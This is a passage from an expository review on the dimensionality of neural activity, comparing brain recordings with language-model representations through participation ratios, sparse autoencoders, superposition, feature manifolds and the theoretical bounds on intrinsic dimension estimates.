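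The estimate fell to about 20 when the mouse saw only 32 natural images. That is hard to interpret, because the average responses to 32 images can span at most 31 dimensions. For striped patterns drifting in 32 directions, the estimate was about 12. Since direction is a single angle, one might expect the responses to form a ring, with an intrinsic dimension of 1. The directions were 11 degrees apart, which may have been too far for the estimator to detect any ring.

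Fadanni and colleagues conclude that the complexity of the stimuli is a main determinant of dimension. Their results fit that explanation, but the recurrent networks were also small, artificial and doing tasks, while the mouse data came from thousands of neurons in an animal that had no task. Strictly speaking, the mouse data therefore don't describe a task manifold, but they do show that the low estimates for the recurrent networks weren't simply a limitation of the method.

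### Whether dimension keeps growing with more neurons

If a recording of 10,000 neurons reveals hundreds of dimensions, a larger one might reveal more. Jason Manley, Alipasha Vaziri and colleagues tested this in 2024 by imaging up to a million neurons across the mouse cortex while the animals ran, groomed or rested. Sixteen dimensions related to behaviour accounted for half the variance. But the number of dimensions with a reliable signal kept growing as the team included more neurons, and showed no sign of levelling off.

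Other groups have found a ceiling. Wang, Mai and colleagues, in *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity*, recorded activity across the brains of larval zebrafish during hunting and spontaneous behaviour, and found that the participation ratio levelled off as they included more neurons. *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* reaches a similar conclusion for mouse visual cortex. Its recordings contained only 125 to 520 neurons each, taken while the mice faced a blank grey screen, so the paper extrapolates to 10,000 neurons with an exact formula for the participation ratio *D*:

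*D* = *N* / (1 + *v*² + (*N* − 1)(*m*² + *s*²))

Here *N* is the number of neurons, *v* measures how much their variances differ, *m* is the average covariance between pairs of neurons, and *s* is the spread of those covariances. The values of *v*, *m* and *s* are relative to the average variance. Suppose every neuron has the same variance and correlations between pairs average zero, with a spread of 0.05. Then *v* and *m* are zero and *s* is 0.05. The formula gives 80 dimensions for 100 neurons, 286 for 1,000, 385 for 10,000 and just under 400 for a million. The correlations are weak, but there are so many pairs that together they keep the number of dimensions below 1/*s*², or 400.

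The extrapolation assumes that these statistics stay the same in a larger population. In a check on recordings of up to 10,000 neurons in mouse frontal cortex, the same prediction made from 275 neurons agreed well with the measured values. In visual cortex, the participation ratio levelled off by a few thousand neurons, at a value in the hundreds.

The paper attributes the ceiling to strong recurrent connections. When connections are strong, one neuron can affect another through long chains of other neurons. These chains differ from pair to pair, which widens the spread of correlations. In the paper's theory, the full network's dimension divided by its number of neurons is (1 − *R*²)², where *R* measures the strength of recurrence and the network becomes unstable when *R* reaches 1. This ratio is 56% when *R* is 0.5 but less than 4% when *R* is 0.9. The estimate of *R* was above 0.8 in 93%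 of the activity states in visual cortex. The low-rank theory also explains dimension by recurrent connections, but it predicts only a handful of dimensions, while this theory allows hundreds.

The studies covered different species, brain areas and numbers of neurons, but most of the disagreement seems to come from how they measured dimension. Manley and colleagues used shared variance component analysis, which finds patterns of activity that two separate groups of neurons have in common. They counted each reliable pattern as one dimension, even if its variance was tiny, whereas the participation ratio gives such a pattern almost no weight. Wang and colleagues point out that when Manley's team applied ordinary principal component analysis to their own data, the dimension levelled off too.

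Both findings can be correct, because weak patterns continue to appear as more neurons are recorded but add almost nothing to the effective dimension. Some of the increase in the number of patterns may reflect better detection, since a weak pattern spread over many neurons is easier to distinguish from noise when more of those neurons are recorded.

### Whether the brain uses the extra dimensions

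Neural activity can be reliable without being useful. According to Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions*, more than 90% of the dimensions in Manley's recordings had no connection to the animals' spontaneous movements or to sensory input. Vaziri suggests that these dimensions could reflect internal states such as hunger or motivation, but he says "We still don't know" what they do.

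There is better evidence that weak dimensions contain information about stimuli. Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, analysed recordings of about 17,000 to 21,000 neurons in each of five mice viewing striped patterns at orientations between 43 and 47 degrees. They asked how well a linear decoder could tell slightly different orientations apart. Each direction in activation space contributes to this ability by the square of the signal along it divided by the variance of the noise along it, so a direction with little activity can be more informative than one with much more. For example, a signal of 1 with a noise variance of 100 contributes 0.01, while a signal of only 0.2 with a noise variance of 1 contributes 0.04.

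Earlier studies had concluded that shared noise caps this information. Moosavi and colleagues found that the strongest noise wasn't aligned closely enough with the signal to cap it. Information grew more slowly than the number of neurons, but their extrapolation showed no ceiling in any of the five mice. In one mouse, it grew roughly as the square root of the number of neurons, so four times as many neurons would provide about twice as much information. The study estimated what an ideal decoder could extract, and it doesn't show that any part of the mouse's brain does so.

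A power law isn't evidence that the dimensions are used either, because untrained networks can produce one. Stringer's *A critical initialization for biological neural networks* compared spontaneous activity in mice with simulated networks whose connections were random but symmetric, and strong enough to bring the network to the edge of instability. The simulated spectra matched those from visual cortex and from recordings across the brain. The comparison doesn't cover responses to images, where the analysis is designed to count only activity that follows the stimuli. The simulated networks could also perform working-memory tasks without any training of their recurrent connections. That fits the exclusive-or argument that extra dimensions are valuable because a readout might need them later, even if none uses them now.

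## The case that activations are sparse sums of many features

The third view concerns what a single activation vector contains, rather than how many directions activity fills. It holds that each vector is a sum of a few features from a large set. A language model can represent an enormous range of things, such as languages, famous bridges and programming errors, but any one word of text involves only a few of them. The activity at each word would therefore combine few features, even though activity across many texts would involve a great many.

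### The linear representation hypothesis

In symbols, the activation vector *x* is

*x* = *z*₁*a*₁ + *z*₂*a*₂ + *z*₃*a*₃ + …

Each *a* is a fixed direction that stands for one feature. The number *z* in front of it is the feature's strength, which is zero for nearly all features at any one moment. The directions form a dictionary, which may have more entries than the space has dimensions. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) writes the sum as *x* = *Az*, where the columns of the matrix *A* are the directions and the vector *z* has at most *K* nonzero entries, all positive.

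Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) popularised it in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They point out that a feature's strength may depend on the input in a very nonlinear way, and that only the step from strengths to activation vector is linear. They expect networks to favour this format because the next layer can use a single weighted sum to pick out a feature stored along a direction.

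Whether a feature has a direction can depend on how researchers define the feature. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes for black and white pieces were right only 62–75% of the time, but probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%.

### Superposition and interference

A 1,000-dimensional space has at most 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions. In superposition, a network stores more features than that by using nearly perpendicular directions, whose number grows exponentially with the dimension. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes superposition as a kind of distributed representation.

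Superposition works only if few features are active at once, because features interfere with one another. Suppose 10,000 features have random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space and 20 of them are active, each with a strength of 1. To read one feature, a neuron takes the dot product of the activation vector and that feature's direction. If the feature is active, it contributes 1 to the result. Each of the other active features contributes the cosine of the angle between its direction and the one being read, which is typically about 0.03 in size and may be positive or negative. Twenty such contributions partly cancel, leaving a total of about 0.14. If each feature had a neuron that responded only above 0.5, the neurons would detect almost every active feature and falsely detect only about two of the 9,980 inactive ones. With 1,000 features active, the interference would be as large as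 the signal.

Elhage and colleagues observed this in a very small network trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and did not represent the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. An active feature then produces a negative value for its opposite, but the network's output passes through a ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero. The two features therefore interfere only when both are active, which happens about 4% of the time. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network represented all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

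The experiment proves that superposition can occur, but Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of the result would carry over to real networks. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect large dictionaries. It proves that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if the next layer has to read each feature with a weighted sum.

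### How a sparse autoencoder finds the dictionary

Nobody knows a language model's dictionary in advance. A sparse autoencoder tries to learn it from a large collection of activation vectors.

1. An encoder estimates the strengths from the activation vector: *z* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ).
2. A sparsity rule limits how many strengths are active. Some autoencoders keep only the *k* largest and set the rest to zero. Others add a penalty for the total strength.
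3. A decoder rebuilds the vector as *x̂* = *W*_d *z* + *b*_d. The columns of *W*_d are the learned directions.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the loss, ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + …). The first term is the reconstruction error, and the number λ sets the price of using the dictionary.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues trained several types of autoencoder on a 4,096-unit layer of Llama 3.1 8B (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, 2026). Their dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 entries, and most had a target of 64, 128 or 256 active entries at a time.

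If a feature has a strength of 1, leaving it out adds 1 to the loss whenever it occurs, while giving it an entry adds only λ. An autoencoder with a limited number of entries should therefore learn the most common features first. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) work this out in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*.

A good reconstruction doesn't prove that the dictionary's entries are the network's own features, because another dictionary might fit equally well. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* partly addresses this problem by proving that, if every combination of features occurs, any other dictionary that fits perfectly and can't be improved in both size and sparsity must sometimes use at least twice as many features to describe one input. But real text doesn't contain every combination.

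### Low-dimensional nearby, high-dimensional overall

This view can reconcile the other two, as the example with 10,000 features shows. Over a large dataset, every feature is active at some point, so the data span all 1,000 dimensions. If the features are independent and equally common, the participation ratio is about 910. Near any one vector, though, the data are only about 20-dimensional, because small changes in the strengths of its 20 active features move it in only 20 directions. The dataset consists of a vast number of flat 20-dimensional pieces at different angles.

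A task that involves few features would have a low dimension by any linear measure. If all its inputs use the same 30 features, their activations span at most 30 dimensions, and subtracting the average activation removes any feature whose strength is constant. Natural images would use many more features, so the sparse-sum view fits both the low estimates for simple tasks and the high ones for rich stimuli.

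The figure of 20 would be hard to confirm by measurement. There are about 10⁶¹ ways to choose 20 features from 10,000, so if all were equally likely, no two vectors in a realistic sample would share the same set. A vector's nearest neighbours would lie on different pieces, and TwoNN or GRIDE would measure the distances between pieces instead of the dimension within one. Combinations recur far more often in real text, but nearest-neighbour estimates in the tens still aren't counts of active features. Bhalla and colleagues' autoencoders had far more active entries than those estimates.

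The argument also assumes that features vary in strength. If each feature were either absent or present at one fixed strength, the data would be isolated points, with a local dimension of zero.

### Circles for days and months

A single direction suits a feature that is simply more or less present. It suits a day of the week less well, because the days form a cycle. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, therefore allow each feature its own small subspace:

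*x* = *V*₁*f*₁ + *V*₂*f*₂ + *V*₃*f*₃ + …

Each *f* is now a short list of numbers, and the matrix *V* places it in the feature's subspace. A few features are still active at once, and their subspaces are nearly perpendicular.

Unless the definition of a feature is restricted, one feature with as many dimensions as the layer would fit any data. Engels and colleagues require a feature to be irreducible, meaning that no rotation or shift splits it into two independent parts or into parts that never occur together. For example, latitude and longitude could be split into two independent features, and dog breeds could be split into many features that never occur together. A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates constrain each other. The tests for irreducibility are statistical and give a score rather than a yes or no.

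To search for such features in GPT-2, the team grouped autoencoder entries that pointed in similar directions and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. Out of 1,000 groups, those for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on irreducibility. In each of the three, the days, months or years formed a circle in the correct order. The strongest principal component usually corresponded to intensity, which made the full shape more like a cone.

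The team then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. To change the starting day, they fitted a circle within the five strongest components of the activity at the day's token. They then swapped the day's position on the circle for another day's and set the rest of the vector to its average over all prompts.

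In early layers, this moved the answer towards the new day almost as effectively as replacing the whole layer's activity, so the circle contained nearly everything the model needed from that token. The intervention usually worked better than replacing the five components, although that comparison is uneven because the rest of the vector could still carry the original day. The plane found by the autoencoder also transferred better between layers. The team subtracted the new answer's score from the original answer's, so a negative value favours the new day. A circle fitted at layer 8 of Mistral and used at layer 6 gave an average of 0.03, compared with −2.32 for the autoencoder's plane.

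GPT-2 has the circles but solved only 8 of the weekday problems and 10 of the month problems, so a model can have a circle without being able to do the arithmetic. A circular arrangement also doesn't establish that the model has one continuous feature. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) gives an example in which separate month-related features are arranged according to how often they are active together. Gupta and colleagues' finding that the weekday circle works as seven separate states is also consistent with separate features. However, when Engels and colleagues gave Mistral phrases such as "very late on Monday", the activity shifted towards the next day.

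Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the linear hypothesis, in which every feature a network uses is a single direction, from a weak version, in which some features are. They treat the circles as evidence against the strong version. The weak version is much harder to refute, because failing to find a direction for one feature doesn't rule out directions for others.

### Counting characters to the end of a line

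*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of a model computing with curved features. The researchers studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens rather than an image of the page, so it has to track how many characters are already on the line, infer the width from earlier lines and determine whether the next word fits. The team wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model predicted the breaks correctly with high probability.

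When the researchers averaged the activation vectors for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve. One number gives the position on the curve, and six dimensions held 95% of its variance. A linear probe still predicted the count almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.985), so a probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model stores the count along a straight line. Ten of the 10 million entries in a sparse dictionary covered the curve. Each was active over a range, such as 35–55 or 45–65 characters, and usually two were active at once.

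Zeroing the activity in this subspace greatly changed the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. In one example, where the line had 42 characters, the team replaced the average pattern for 42 with the average patterns for other counts. Making this swap within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

The curve's shape helps with the next step, comparing the count with the line width, which the model stores on a similar curve. An attention head, the part of a transformer that compares tokens, rotates one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. Multiplying the two vectors then gives a large result when the line is nearly full. This works because the product of two vectors on a circle is the cosine of the difference between their angles, which is largest when the angles match. If the numbers were on a straight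 line, their product would keep growing as either one grew, so it wouldn't show whether they matched.

Several heads use different offsets, and their combined output represents the number of characters remaining. Late layers represent this number and the length of the next word in perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

Gurnee and colleagues explain the six dimensions as a compromise. Giving each of the 150 counts its own perpendicular direction would use too many dimensions. Spacing the counts equally along one ray would make the largest vector 150 times as long as the smallest. A curve that ripples through a few dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable and all the vectors similar in length.

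### Why one number gives a bent curve

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, offer a more general explanation. They define a feature as a set of possible values with distances between them, such as the dates of a year. They assume that the model maps these values continuously to directions in activation space, with a different direction for each value. A range of years then becomes a curve, and the dates of a year become a loop.

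The curve bends because later layers may need more than the value itself. If a value *z* runs from 0 to 1, a weighted sum can recover it from a simple arc. If later layers also need *z*² and *z*³, the curve needs a separate coordinate for each, as in (*z*, *z*², *z*³), and so twists through three dimensions. The exclusive-or problem needed an extra dimension for the same reason.

Modell and colleagues also work out what distances along such a curve mean. They assume that the similarity of two directions depends on how far apart their values are, at least for nearby values.

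1. For values a small distance δ apart, the cosine between their directions is about 1 − *c*δ², where *c* is a constant.
2. Two vectors of length 1 are √(2 − 2 × cosine) apart, which here is √(2*c*) × δ.
3. Adding up many small steps, the length of any path along the curve is √(2*c*) times the distance covered in the feature's values.

Distances along the curve should therefore be proportional to distances between the values, even if straight-line distances through the space are not. For dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model, the two had a correlation of 0.97 after the team reduced the data to a few principal components. For twentieth-century years in GPT-2, the order along the curve was almost perfect, but the distances were not proportional to the differences between years. They did fit, with a correlation of 0.99, when the researchers replaced each year with the logarithm of its distance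 from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release. On that scale, 1998 and 1999 are nearly six times as far apart as 1900 and 1901. This is plausible for a model whose training text contains more about recent years, but the team adopted the logarithmic scale only after the ordinary one didn't fit.

### Whether sparse autoencoders capture the curves

An autoencoder's entries are straight directions, and it can use them to represent a curve in two ways. In what Bhalla and colleagues call capture, a small group of entries can span the flat subspace that contains the curve, with the same group active at every point. In what they call tiling, each entry can cover one piece of the curve, so different entries are active at different points.

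The penalty on total strength favours tiling. Building a point on a circle of radius 1 from two perpendicular entries, when the point lies halfway between them, takes a strength of 0.71 from each, for a total of 1.41. An entry pointing straight at the point needs a strength of only 1. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that adding such an entry lowers the loss even when the existing ones already span the space, as long as the penalty isn't too large. They also prove that if fewer entries may be active at once than the subspace has dimensions, the number of entries must grow as the permitted error shrinks. With one entry active at a time and a permitted error of 5% of the radius, each entry covers less than 6 degrees, so a circle takes 63 entries.

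Tiling could leave rarer features without any entries. In a simulation by Michaud and colleagues, an autoencoder with 100 million entries found only 3 million features because one common curved feature took up so many entries. They don't know whether this happens in practice. When their artificial features also varied in distance from the origin, as the cone-shaped weekday feature does, the autoencoders stopped adding entries early.

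Bhalla and colleagues began with artificial data whose structure they knew. They placed 48 shapes, including circles, spheres, spirals and Möbius strips, in a 128-dimensional space and made each data point by adding together points from a few of them. Autoencoders with 512 entries captured the shapes best when about four entries were active at once. When fewer were active, different entries covered different parts of each shape, which the team calls shattering. When more were active, many were redundant at each point and no small group of entries accounted for the shape, which they call dilution.

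They then collected activations from Llama 3.1 8B for colours, temperatures, ages, days, years and other concepts that vary along a scale. They analysed only autoencoders that accounted for more than 85% of the variance. For each concept, they added entries one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most of what remained. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of entries exceeded the number of dimensions the shape occupied, so the autoencoders hadn't captured the shape with a compact group of entries. Among the entries for calendar years, some responded to the last digit and so became active once a decade, while others indicated the decade.

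The team calls this dilution, which lies between pure capture and pure shattering. The autoencoders preserved the geometry but scattered it across many entries. Although individual entries matched poorly between autoencoders, the overall arrangement of points on a given shape matched well. This suggests the shapes are more stable objects of study than the entries.

A researcher would still need to know which entries belong together. To estimate this, Bhalla and colleagues fitted an Ising model, which measures how strongly each pair of entries tends to be active together or to exclude each other, after accounting for all the other entries. Strong links of either kind suggest that two entries describe the same shape. In a test on three known shapes with three entries each, the Ising model and a simpler measure of joint activity separated the groups most clearly. Similarity of direction, which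 Engels and colleagues had used to find the circles, did not separate them. With the Ising model, Bhalla and colleagues also found a shape that nobody had been looking for, which tracked the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text.

Another remedy is to build the dictionary from small subspaces instead of single directions. Dalili and Mahdavi do this and apply the sparsity rule to whole subspaces. In Mistral 7B, one subspace contained the complete ring of months. In their comparisons on GPT-2, however, the method reconstructed activations less accurately than standard autoencoders.

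### Testing competing shapes

A ring on a plot may partly result from the analyst's choice of components. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) compares several shapes using the same test. Each shape specifies how far apart any two labelled inputs should be. For example, 31 December and 1 January should be neighbours on a circle but at opposite ends of a line. The method fits a linear projection of the activity into three dimensions to match those distances as closely as possible, then measures the mismatch on held-out inputs.

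They tested models with 2 to 70 billion parameters on questions about time. Each prompt described three people and asked, for instance, which of them took a bus first. Calendar dates fitted a circle best in nearly every model. But when the question was who did something in a particular season, the same dates formed clusters by the end of the prompt, so the geometry depended on the task as well as the concept. Durations fitted a logarithmic line, but this may be because the durations in the prompts were spaced logarithmically.

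The team also added noise to the activations of Llama 3.2 3B. Noise in as few as two of the dimensions they had identified reduced accuracy, while noise in random subspaces of up to about 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. Several shapes often fitted almost equally well, and the researchers needed 500 rounds of resampling to separate them. Tiblias and colleagues suggest that a model may hold more than one valid arrangement of the same concept. Their method can find only shapes that someone has proposed.

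*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) looks for manifolds without assuming their shape in advance. The method takes a label for each input, such as a release date, and searches for functions of the label that a weighted sum of the activations can predict. These functions serve as the manifold's coordinates. In Llama 2 7B, five functions of the release dates of songs, films and books roughly separated the decades, and steering along the resulting curve shifted the model's answers towards chosen years. For places in the United States, two numbers specify a location, but the 32 strongest functions picked out many individual states.

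## Whether the reported dimension belongs to the network

When a researcher reports that a layer has 14 dimensions, that number can change with the inputs, the task or the estimator, even if the network stays the same. We start with the estimator because one of the most common findings about dimension conflicts with a theorem.

### A proof that dimension can't rise between layers

Many studies report that intrinsic dimension rises through a network's early layers. Schulte and Rügamer prove that this is impossible if "dimension" has its usual mathematical meaning.

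Their main proof concerns the pointwise dimension, which maximum likelihood, TwoNN and GRIDE are designed to estimate. If the share of the data within distance *r* of a point shrinks like *r*ᵈ as *r* approaches zero, the dimension at that point is *d*. More exactly, *d* is the limit of log(share)/log(*r*).

The proof assumes that each layer is a Lipschitz map, meaning that it stretches distances by at most a fixed factor *L*.

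1. Take a point *x* with dimension *d*, and let *y* be the point to which the layer sends it. For simplicity, suppose that a small ball of radius ρ around *x* holds a share ρᵈ of the data.
2. The layer sends every point in that ball to within *L*ρ of *y*. So the ball of radius *r* = *L*ρ around *y* holds at least the same share, which is (*r*/*L*)ᵈ.
3. The logarithm of that share is *d* log *r* − *d* log *L*. Dividing by log *r*, which is negative for a small radius, turns "at least" into "at most". The ratio log(share)/log(*r*) at *y* is therefore at most *d* − *d* log *L*/log *r*.
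4. As *r* approaches zero, log *r* goes to minus infinity and the second term vanishes. The dimension at *y* is at most *d*.

A layer can therefore squash a surface into a line but can't spread a line into a surface. The result also holds if the data lie on several separate manifolds. Linear layers, ReLU, normalisation and residual additions are Lipschitz. Standard attention is Lipschitz only when its inputs are bounded, so for transformers the theorem applies within a bounded region. It doesn't cover layers that switch abruptly, such as those that send each token only to its highest-scoring sub-networks.

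Researchers who compare layers despite the estimators' known bias assume that the error is similar in each layer. But if the estimates rise where the true dimension can only fall or stay level, the error must change from layer to layer. Schulte and Rügamer still found the rise when they estimated the dimension separately for each of seven ImageNet categories, so mixing different kinds of image doesn't explain it. In their tests on balls of known dimension, the estimates were still too low when they used more neighbours.

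Language models are a more extreme case. A vocabulary is finite, so one could list every possible prompt and every activation vector the model can produce. Each vector that occurs has some positive probability, and the share of the data in a ball around it never falls below that probability, however small the ball. The pointwise dimension is therefore zero in every layer, so what GRIDE detects in a language model isn't the dimension in the theorem.

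### What the estimates might measure instead

Schulte and Rügamer used 10,000 Wikipedia passages and three language models to look for the cause of the profiles. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which pushed their ratios towards 1. For example, if every point's two nearest neighbours are at distances of 10 and 11, the TwoNN estimate of the dimension is 1/log(11/10), or about 10.5. Adding 10 to both distances raises the estimate to about 20.5.

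The width of the layers can't be responsible, because it was 4,096 throughout. The average angle between vectors hardly changed either. The vectors did grow longer from layer to layer, and their lengths closely tracked the distances between neighbours. Schulte and Rügamer think this expansion drives the profiles. But length can't be the whole explanation, because doubling every vector's length doubles both distances, to 20 and 22 in the example, and leaves the estimate at 10.5. In image classifiers, the vectors tended to get shorter through the layers, yet the estimates still rose early on.

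The entropy of the variance shares, from which effective rank is calculated, was a better match. It rose and fell with the dimension estimates in language models, image classifiers and vision transformers. Schulte and Rügamer therefore suggest that the profiles reflect how evenly variance is spread over linear directions. They base this on the resemblance between the two sets of curves and don't derive one from the other. The two quantities can also differ completely, as they do for the ten-wave curve.

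Defenders of the estimates can reply that every estimate uses neighbours at a finite distance rather than in the limit, and at a finite distance a Lipschitz map can raise the dimension. For example, a thread 1 millimetre thick can be wound into a tight ball. Winding doesn't stretch the thread, so *L* is 1. If the samples are about 10 centimetres apart along the thread, the nearest neighbours of each one in the ball are a few millimetres away on other strands. TwoNN gives about 1 for the straight thread and about 3 for the ball. Both values correctly describe how the points are arranged at that spacing.

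The proof allows for this. With *d* = 2 and *L* = 10, the upper bound on the ratio in step 3 is 3 at a radius of 0.01 and 2.2 at a radius of 10⁻¹⁰, and it falls to 2 only as the radius approaches zero.

Evidence also suggests that the rise in language models isn't specific to one scale. Osman and colleagues found a fairly stable peak in the middle layers using neighbourhoods of 16 to 512 points. Cheng and colleagues' controls also suggest that the peak doesn't come from a constant upward or downward error in the estimator, because such an error would have produced it in untrained models and on shuffled text too.

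Measuring dimension at a finite scale seems reasonable, but the result is no longer the number of coordinates needed to locate a point. The wound thread has an estimated dimension of 3, although one coordinate is enough to locate any point on it. The estimate also depends on how densely the samples cover the manifold, so it describes the network and the dataset together. Schulte and Rügamer propose that a reliable estimator should never give a higher dimension after a Lipschitz layer. That test is sensible for estimating dimension in the limit of small scales, but it would reject a finite-scale estimator for correctly detecting that the thread had been wound up.

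### Nouns, prepositions and repeated words

Osman and colleagues show how much the dataset can affect the measured dimension. They took 10,000 passages ending in a noun and 10,000 ending in a preposition, recorded the last token's vector in the language model Qwen3-8B, and estimated the dimension of each set using GRIDE with the 64th and 128th neighbours. The estimate was clearly higher for nouns in nearly every layer. One possible interpretation is that nouns have richer meanings.

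But the noun passages ended in more than 2,600 different words, and the preposition passages in about 43. When the team used 25 words of each kind, with 400 passages per word, prepositions had the higher dimension instead.

The explanation depends on whether a point's neighbours end in the same word. Suppose *N* passages end in *n* different words, with *m* = *N*/*n* passages per word, and passages ending in the same word lie closer together than passages ending in different words.

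1. Each point has *m* − 1 others that share its word.
2. Its *k*th nearest neighbour can share its word only if *k* is smaller than *m*.
3. As the number of words increases, *m* falls. The *k*th neighbour first has to be a different word when *m* equals *k*.
4. At that point *N*/*n* = *k*, so *n* = *N*/*k*.

For 10,000 passages and *k* = 128, the transition begins at 10,000/128, or about 78 words. Below that, GRIDE measures how one word's vector varies between contexts, which Osman and colleagues call the local regime. The transition ends at 10,000/64, or about 156 words, because GRIDE also uses the 64th neighbour, which then has to be a different word. Above that, GRIDE measures how different words are arranged relative to one another, the global regime. During the transition, the estimate mixes the two.

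The original comparison therefore measured different things for nouns and prepositions. Each noun had about four passages, which put the nouns in the global regime, while each preposition had about 230 on average, which put most prepositions in the local regime. With 400 passages per word, both groups were in the local regime. The reversed result means that, at that scale, a typical preposition's vectors vary in more ways across contexts than a typical noun's. It doesn't show which class of words as a whole has more dimensions.

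Osman and colleagues tested the formula on 11 sets of passages, with the number of different final nouns in a set ranging from one to 10,000. Adding nouns lowered the estimate in the local regime and raised it in the global regime, until it levelled off. The change between regimes came where the formula predicts at all six neighbourhood sizes and in eight models, and maximum likelihood gave the same result as GRIDE.

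The assumption about clusters held best in the early and middle layers, where nearly all of a point's closest neighbours shared its word. In the most varied sets, that share had fallen to between 20% and 40% by the last layers. Sets near the transition also showed a second, sharper peak in late layers. The team attributes this peak to the change of regime, but it could easily be mistaken for a new stage of processing.

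This is a problem for comparisons between tasks. If every question in a multiple-choice test ends with the same word, such as "Answer", the whole dataset is in the local regime with respect to words, whereas passages of general text end in many different words. That difference alone could give the test a lower dimension, even if the model did nothing special to compress the task. Subject matter or prompt format might also create clusters, and their effects would be harder to predict.

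### How a simple task limits dimension

In brain recordings, the task itself can keep the dimension low. Feulner and Clopath give this as one of two possible reasons for low-dimensional activity, along with structured connections. In *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017) work out how strongly the task limits the dimension of activity averaged over many repetitions.

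Suppose that a monkey's reach lasts for a time *T*, and that the population's activity takes a time τ to change appreciably. The path through activation space can turn into a new dimension only about once every τ, so the number of dimensions it can explore is roughly proportional to *T*/τ. The direction of the reach sets a similar limit. If activity is similar for reaches less than an angle Δ apart, a full circle of directions allows a number of dimensions proportional to 2π/Δ. The theory gives a constant of √(2/π), or about 0.80, for each variable. Multiplying the two limits gives an upper bound on the participation ratio *D*:

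*D* ≤ (2/π) × (*T*/τ) × (2π/Δ) = 4*T*/(τΔ)

Gao and colleagues call this bound the neural task complexity. For one monkey, *T* was 600 milliseconds, τ was 126 milliseconds and Δ was 1.82 radians, or about 104 degrees. The bound is about 10.5, the product of 3.8 dimensions for time and 2.75 for direction. The participation ratio measured from 109 neurons was 7.1, which looks like much weaker evidence that the circuit confines its activity when compared with the bound than when compared with the number of neurons.

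If the unrecorded neurons resemble the recorded ones, recording all of the roughly 500 million neurons in the monkey's motor cortex wouldn't take the dimension above 10.5. The team couldn't add neurons, but discarding a third or two-thirds of the recorded ones hardly changed the number of dimensions the activity explored over time or across directions. Shorter stretches of the reach had fewer dimensions, as the theory predicts.

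Gao and colleagues conclude that the activity is as high-dimensional as the task and its own smoothness allow. That is generous, since the first monkey's activity reached 68% of its bound and a second monkey's reached only 53%, with 4.6 dimensions out of a possible 8.6. They also prove that a random smooth surface would reach the bound, so the circuit may be constraining the activity somewhat. A circuit's activity can stay far below the bound, as in their example of a fast circuit whose connections amplify only a few directions. Low-rank connectivity would be a more convincing explanation in a case like that, where the dimension is well below both the number of neurons and the task complexity.

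The bound doesn't depend on the task alone either, because τ and Δ come from the recorded activity. A slow network has a lower bound than a fast one doing the same task. Surya Ganguli, who helped develop the theory, said in the Simons Foundation's *The Dimension Question* that dimension depends on how the brain encodes a task as well as on the task's complexity.

The limit on intrinsic dimension is even stricter. Trial-averaged activity is a smooth function of time and direction, so by the Lipschitz theorem its intrinsic dimension is at most 2. Averaging removes anything that varied independently of those two variables, such as the monkey's alertness. Finding a two-dimensional surface in such data is therefore no evidence about the circuit. The limits don't apply to recordings like Manley and colleagues', in which mice behaved freely and activity wasn't averaged over repeated trials.

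The activity of the same neurons can also have different dimensions at different times. Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016), in *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity*, recorded small groups of neurons in the taste cortex of rats. As they included more neurons, the participation ratio increased faster between trials than in the five seconds after a taste reached the tongue. The estimates also depended on the number and length of the trials. A single figure for the dimension of taste cortex would be misleading without these conditions.

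Gao and Ganguli (2015) conclude in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience* that experimenters who want richer data need harder tasks, and that recording more neurons alone won't help. In their theory, the number of neurons needed to recover the shape of the activity grows only with the logarithm of task complexity. This assumes the activity is spread across many neurons. If only a few are active at a time, a random sample can miss them and badly distort the shape.

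### Smooth curves from random walks

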